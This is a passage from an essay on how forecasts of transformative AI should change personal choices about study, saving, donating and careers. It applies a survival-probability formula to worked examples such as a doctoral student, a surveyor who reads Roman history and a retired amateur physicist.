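N + S(t) × L + B.

N is what the hour brings now, such as enjoyment or understanding. L is what it will bring t years from now if the change hasn't come by then. S(t), the survival probability, is the chance that it hasn't. B is anything people can get only before the change, such as being first to prove a theorem. If the proof would take two years, B must also be multiplied by S(2). The hour is well spent if the total is higher than for the best alternative.

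The easiest way to get S(t) from a forecast is to assume that the change, if it hasn't come yet, has the same chance of coming each year. With a three-year median, the chance that it still hasn't come is a half after three years and a quarter after six, so S(t) = 2^(−t/3). This means a 21 per cent chance each year. For a median of m years, S(t) = 2^(−t/m).

| Years until the later return | S(t) with a three-year median | S(t) with an eight-year median |
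|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

If the median timeline is three years, a one-year project loses about a fifth of its later value and a five-year degree loses more than two-thirds. With a median of eight years, which is closer to the working estimate of even odds by about 2035, the degree loses only about a third. Someone who reads purely for pleasure can ignore the table, because N is the same in every row.

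How many hours to give up depends on how the benefit grows with the hours, as well as on the lower value of each hour. For money, *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests saving X per cent as much as you would in a normal world. With S(t) in place of X and an eight-year median, the same rule would cut study of a skill that pays off in five years from ten hours a week to six and a half. This is exactly right if every doubling of the hours adds the same benefit. If the benefit grows with the square root of the hours, the best number is proportional to the square of S(t), which gives about four hours. Either cut applies only to hours that people spend for the later return.

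### What the constant chance leaves out

Real forecasts put more probability on very early and very late dates than a constant yearly chance does. *My AI Opinions* (2026), a blog post from June, gives AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. A constant yearly chance with the same median would give about 12 per cent by the end of 2027 and 80 per cent by the end of 2045. The difference is larger in the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examined, which gives a 10 per cent chance of a wait of more than 25 years. A constant chance with the same four-year median would give about 1 per cent. Assuming a constant chance therefore makes very long projects look worse than they are.

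It also implies that people learn nothing by waiting. If the change hasn't come by 2028, someone using a three-year median would still expect it to be three years away. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post written before the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, proposed instead that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared.

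That makes sense for anyone who doesn't know whether AI is developing quickly or slowly. If a person gives equal odds to a fast world with a two-year median and a slow one with a fifteen-year median, a five-year project has a 49 per cent chance of finishing before the change. If four years pass without the change, the slow world becomes much more likely, and a new five-year project has a 65 per cent chance. A year of unexpectedly fast progress, like 2026, has the opposite effect.

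The change may also not have a single date. In *You will be OK*, written around the start of 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at an AI company, expects that people won't agree on when AGI arrived until six months or a year afterwards, as happens with recessions. AI will also reach different fields at different times, so a translator and a reader of novels should use different values of S(t), even if they agree about every forecast. Most of the forecasts are for AI that matches the best experts. People may be able to contribute for some time after that, so using those dates will often make S(t) too low.

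Finally, the model assumes that the change destroys all of L. If a share k of the later return would survive it, S(t) should be replaced by

S(t) + k × [1 − S(t)].

With a three-year median, the multiplier for a five-year project rises from 0.31 to 0.66 if k, the share of the project's value that would survive AI's arrival, is a half instead of zero. Moving the median from three years to eight would raise the multiplier about as much, so people may learn more by asking how much of a project's value would survive than by reading another forecast.

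If people survive the arrival of advanced AI, knowledge they want for themselves will mostly keep its value, but their skills will mostly stop earning them money. Vladimir_Nesov argued that some unfinished research will also keep its value because AI can continue it. One commenter on that argument gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of collecting data on very slow processes. A superintelligence could analyse twenty years of blood samples in an afternoon, but only if somebody had started collecting them twenty years earlier.

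### Sprinting or investing

A first-year student who wanted to work on AI safety posted a calculation for a simpler version of this choice on a forum for effective altruists. The student could either retrain full time to contribute as soon as possible or stay at university to build skills, and guessed how much good each option would do.

| Choice | Short timelines | Medium timelines |
|---|---|---|
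| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest in skills | 0 | 50 |

If p is the probability of short timelines, sprinting brings 5p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 + 3p, and investing brings 50(1 − p). At even odds the results are 3.5 and 25. They are equal when

2 + 3p = 50 − 50p,

which gives p = 48/53, or about 91 per cent. The student should sprint only if they are more confident than that in short timelines.

The 91 per cent threshold depends on the value of 50 for investing, which the student made up. Hardly any forecaster is that confident of anything about AI, so with this value investing seems the better choice. If investing would bring only 10, the two choices are equal when 2 + 3p = 10 − 10p, and the threshold falls to 8/13, or about 62 per cent. If it would bring 7, the threshold is exactly 50 per cent.

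The threshold can also be expressed as a median. If the investment takes five years to pay off and the yearly chance is constant, a student who expects 50 should sprint only if their median is below a year and a half, while a student who expects 10 should sprint if theirs is below about three years and seven months. If both have a three-year median, only the second student should sprint. Students could better estimate their own figure by asking people who stayed at university what they can do now that they couldn't have done otherwise.

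The calculation also assumes that a student who sprints never goes back. Suppose instead that the student takes a year off and returns to university if AI is progressing more slowly than expected. This plan brings 3 in the short case and 40 in the medium case. The threshold falls from 91 per cent to 77 per cent because the student loses less by being wrong. The student still has to be fairly confident of short timelines, but the decision is much less risky if the university holds the place open for a year.

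### Planning for the worlds where a choice matters

In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) expected serious changes from AI within two to five years. He works on detecting new pathogens, which AI may help people create, so he planned for these changes at work. He mostly ignored AI in his plans at home. He bought solar panels after looking at past electricity prices, booked dance performances a year or more ahead, and saved for retirement.

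His reason was that if AI becomes extremely capable, people will probably end up rich or dead, and his savings won't matter much in either case. They matter most if AI turns out to be no more transformative than the internet. Suppose saving would improve his life by 10 units in that world and by 0.5 in the others. If that world has only a 10 per cent chance, it still contributes 1 unit to the average benefit of saving, while all the others together contribute 0.45.

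A commenter gave similar advice in the LessWrong thread *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*. A 19-year-old in the first year of a mathematics degree expected AGI by graduation in 2027, and was thinking of learning a trade or spending two or three years travelling and going to parties. The commenter suggested basing the decision on the plausible worlds where it matters more, because leaving university wouldn't gain much if civilisation was about to collapse anyway. Another commenter, who had lived in a country with high unemployment, warned that well-paid trades fill up quickly there and that people put off repairs. A third, who had left a master's degree because of AI, advised against dropping out and suggested taking a break or changing subject first.

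But Kaufman's argument works better for savings than for study. Money in a retirement account is no use until later, whereas a student has to live through three years at university whenever the change comes. The 19-year-old found the degree hard and didn't much enjoy it. If the change comes in 2028, the degree would take up most of the student's time before it, so the choice would matter a good deal even then. For a student who loved mathematics, the same point would be a reason to stay.

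Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues more broadly that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for people who think AI will probably kill everyone fairly soon. He reasons that a normal future might still happen, and that being ready for it is good for people now. Those who aren't ready become anxious as the bills come due, worry the people who love them, and find it harder to admit a mistake. He thinks living as though there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month but feels empty after that. He would have people bring forward a few of the things they most want to do, but not take on large debts other than a mortgage.

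He mentions that RAND staff during the Cold War didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they expected to die in a nuclear war. He doesn't think this was crazy, given how close the world came to one. But staff who lived to 65 would have needed the money.

Most of his reasons don't depend on the date, because they are about how people feel before the change. They do depend on his judgement of human nature, which he supports with anecdotes. Some of his practical advice has aged less well. He recommended learning to code over learning other things, and added that if AI wiped out demand for programmers, this would be the least of their worries. By 2026, AI could often complete enormous software engineering jobs when the results were easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Someone who learned to code in 2023 has had three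 years' use from it, but a new programmer looking for work might disagree with him about how much a loss of demand matters. His advice to stay healthy and flexible has held up better.

### Choices that matter most if the change comes soon

Kaufman has since shown the limits of his own argument. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reports that he and his wife gave away 81 per cent of their income in 2025, partly by taking $72,000 out of their savings. He now thinks they should also stop paying into their retirement accounts. He still believes the savings would improve their lives only in a fairly normal world, but he considers that world less likely than he did, and puts the chance of a substantially changed one by 2028 at about 55 per cent. He also thinks money can do unusual good before the change, when it might help prevent a disaster. Saving leaves him less to give during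 that period, so the choice between saving and giving matters a great deal in the worlds he had set aside.

A commenter on Ord's essay generalises the point, arguing that most people working on AI should concentrate on short timelines because the danger is greater, it is easier to plan for a world that looks like today's, and the work usually remains useful if timelines turn out to be longer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues instead that the best focus depends on what a person has to offer. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more if AI research is automated by about 2035 than if it is automated by the end of 2027, because society would be better prepared. If a researcher could cut the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the later case, they would have to cut it by more than about one and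 a half points in the earlier case to do more good there.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this. Donors probably can't, because new projects take time to absorb large sums. People who want to improve society in other ways, assuming no takeover, should probably plan for more than ten years. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its estimates rest on guesses about things like China's future influence.

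The best reply to the objection is that people don't have to plan their whole lives around one future. Kaufman donates as if the change were close but keeps enough that he won't be destitute if it isn't. His house is two-thirds paid off, and he would have about $1 million left after paying off the rest. Most people have less to fall back on. One of Barak's readers complained that the young can't afford to bet on several futures at once and that experts who disagree give them no help in choosing one. This is a serious problem for investments, but many ways of hedging with time require little commitment. For example, it takes only an email to ask for a leave of absence and an evening to read some Roman history.

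### A plan made in 2023

In April 2023, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* that he had decided to act as if he had four years before AI developments should substantially change how he spent his time, and three more before AI had transformed the world unrecognisably. His median estimate for the first period was longer than four years.

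He compared himself to a student starting a four-year degree. Each month was about 2 per cent of it, too much to waste but not enough to panic about. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year and guessed that this had made him less productive. He planned to spend about 70 per cent of his effort on his current research and 20 per cent on learning things with no immediate benefit, beginning with the theory behind AI image generators and similar models. He also wanted to talk to AI companies now and then, because he might need to work with them later.

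A colleague looked back on the plan about two years later. Redwood had already moved from speculative research to simpler methods that companies might use, and was dealing with the companies much more. The colleague's median estimate for AI that was clearly transformative, or nearly so, was now about four years away, with more weight than before on drastic change within a year or two. The colleague was therefore less sure that newcomers to the field should think of themselves as first-year students, though the advice to feel less rushed still seemed relevant. In 2026, another update from Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, about twice the previous estimate.

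The first four years end in April 2027, and Shlegeris seems to have chosen a reasonable number, though possibly by luck. Better still, his plan would have worked tolerably well with the wrong number. The 20 per cent he set aside for learning was small enough not to regret if AI had arrived in 2025 and large enough to be useful if it takes until 2040. Redwood also changed its research when the situation changed, before the four years were up.

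Two of Shlegeris's readers had to make the decision with fewer advantages. One was a first-year university student who felt gloomy about the future and asked how to spend the time. Someone replied that the student should campaign for a worldwide halt to AGI, since other work was like rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. The other taught history on temporary contracts and was considering a second four-year degree, in computer science, but suspected that AI would make beginners' programming skills useless before the degree was finished. A degree begun that autumn would finish in 2027, and the suspicion now looks well founded. Someone who leaves the humanities for a technical field because AI is coming can easily end up depending on slow AI progress for longer than someone who stays.

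### A doctoral student

Suppose an ecologist has a place on a five-year doctoral course and an offer of a job restoring wetlands. In this invented example, she values doing the research at 2 a year more than an ordinary job, and the wetlands job at 9 a year. The doctorate would also be worth 50 to her through the career it opens up, but only if she finishes it before the change. She should count the yearly returns only until the change. On average, 3.0 of the next five years will pass before the change if the median is three years, and 4.1 if it is eight.

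| Time left on the doctorate | Median | Value of the doctorate | Value of the job over the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 3 years | 22 | 27 |
| Five years | 8 years | 41 | 37 |
| Eighteen months | 3 years | 38 | 11 |
| Eighteen months | 8 years | 47 | 13 |

At the start of the doctorate, she should take the job if her median timeline is below about five years and choose the doctorate if it is above. The doctorate is slightly ahead on the working estimate. If she has eighteen months left, she should finish on any plausible forecast. Even with a one-year median, finishing scores 20 and the job scores 8, because a short stretch of work brings the whole benefit of the degree.

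Much of the public advice on this subject leaves out probabilities. *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2025) reports the view of Jad Tarifi, who founded an AI company, that AI will catch up before students on such long courses graduate, which amounts to setting S(t) at zero. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, doctorates take from three to seven years depending on the country. With a three-year median, S(t) is 0.50 for the shortest and 0.20 for the longest, so an applicant could improve the odds of finishing before AI catches up by choosing a country with shorter doctorates.

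Alex Lawsen (2023) did a similar calculation as a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. At the time, the median forecast for AGI on a public forecasting site was July 2027, with a 9 per cent chance that it had already arrived and a 41 per cent chance that it would take more than six years. A career started six years late would therefore keep 41/91, or 45 per cent, of its value, and the delay would be worth it if training made the person a bit more than twice as effective. Lawsen thought this was too gloomy, because doctoral students do useful research during their training and work after AGI may be worth something. How well a student suits a particular project and supervisor could easily matter more than any of these considerations.

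One reply to Lawsen was that work on AI safety is worth several times more now than in ten years, because the field is small and some research has to be done in sequence. That could change the answer for a student going into AI safety, but it doesn't apply to studying wetlands.

Lawsen also pointed out that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to get into one. The ecologist's sums are based on a single decision for all five years. If she can start, review the forecasts after a year, and still find a job restoring wetlands, the doctorate is worth more than the table shows. If the job is a rare one and she could reapply for the doctorate next year, the same reasoning favours the job.

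### A professional who reads history at night

A 45-year-old building surveyor reads Roman history for six hours a week. He could spend three of those hours on a course for a year and earn a certificate that would raise his pay. An hour of history is worth 5 units of value to him that evening and nothing later. An hour on the course is no fun, but it would bring him 1.2 units a year for the nine years after he finished, a total of 10.8 if nothing interrupted them.

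With an eight-year median, he can expect about 5.7 of those nine years to come before the change, so an hour on the course is worth 6.9 and he should take it. With a three-year median, he can expect only 3.0 of them, so the hour is worth 3.6 and he should keep reading about Rome. The shorter timeline gives him a reason to spend more time on history because it lowers the value of the course and leaves the value of history unchanged.

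His answer depends mainly on how much he enjoys history and how much the certificate would bring each year. If the certificate would also protect him from redundancy while AI takes over part of his profession, it might be worth 2 a year. An hour on the course would then be worth 6.0 even with a three-year median, and the course would be the better choice. He can ask employers whether it would protect him, and he should probably do so before spending more evenings reading about AI, because he enjoys that less than reading Tacitus and it won't make the date any clearer.

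### A retired amateur

A 76-year-old retired electrician wants to understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and needs about three years to learn the mathematics. He has no career to protect and doesn't expect to discover anything, so B is zero. Most of what he hopes for would survive the change, since AI can't understand the theory for him. Suppose he sets k at 0.7 to allow for the chance that the change kills him or leaves him unable to study.

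The multiplier on his later return is 0.93 with an eight-year median and 0.85 with a three-year median. He also has to be well enough to study in three years. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, the multipliers fall to 0.74 and 0.68. If bad news from his doctor lowers the chance to 60 per cent, they fall to 0.56 and 0.51. His health therefore affects the multiplier far more than whether he believes Kokotajlo or Erdil.

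He has always had to plan around an uncertain date, and the sensible way to do it is the same as before anyone worried about AI. He could begin with special relativity, which needs little more than school algebra, and understand within a month why moving clocks run slow. He might go on to reach the curvature of space-time at 79, but the earlier study would be worthwhile even if he didn't.
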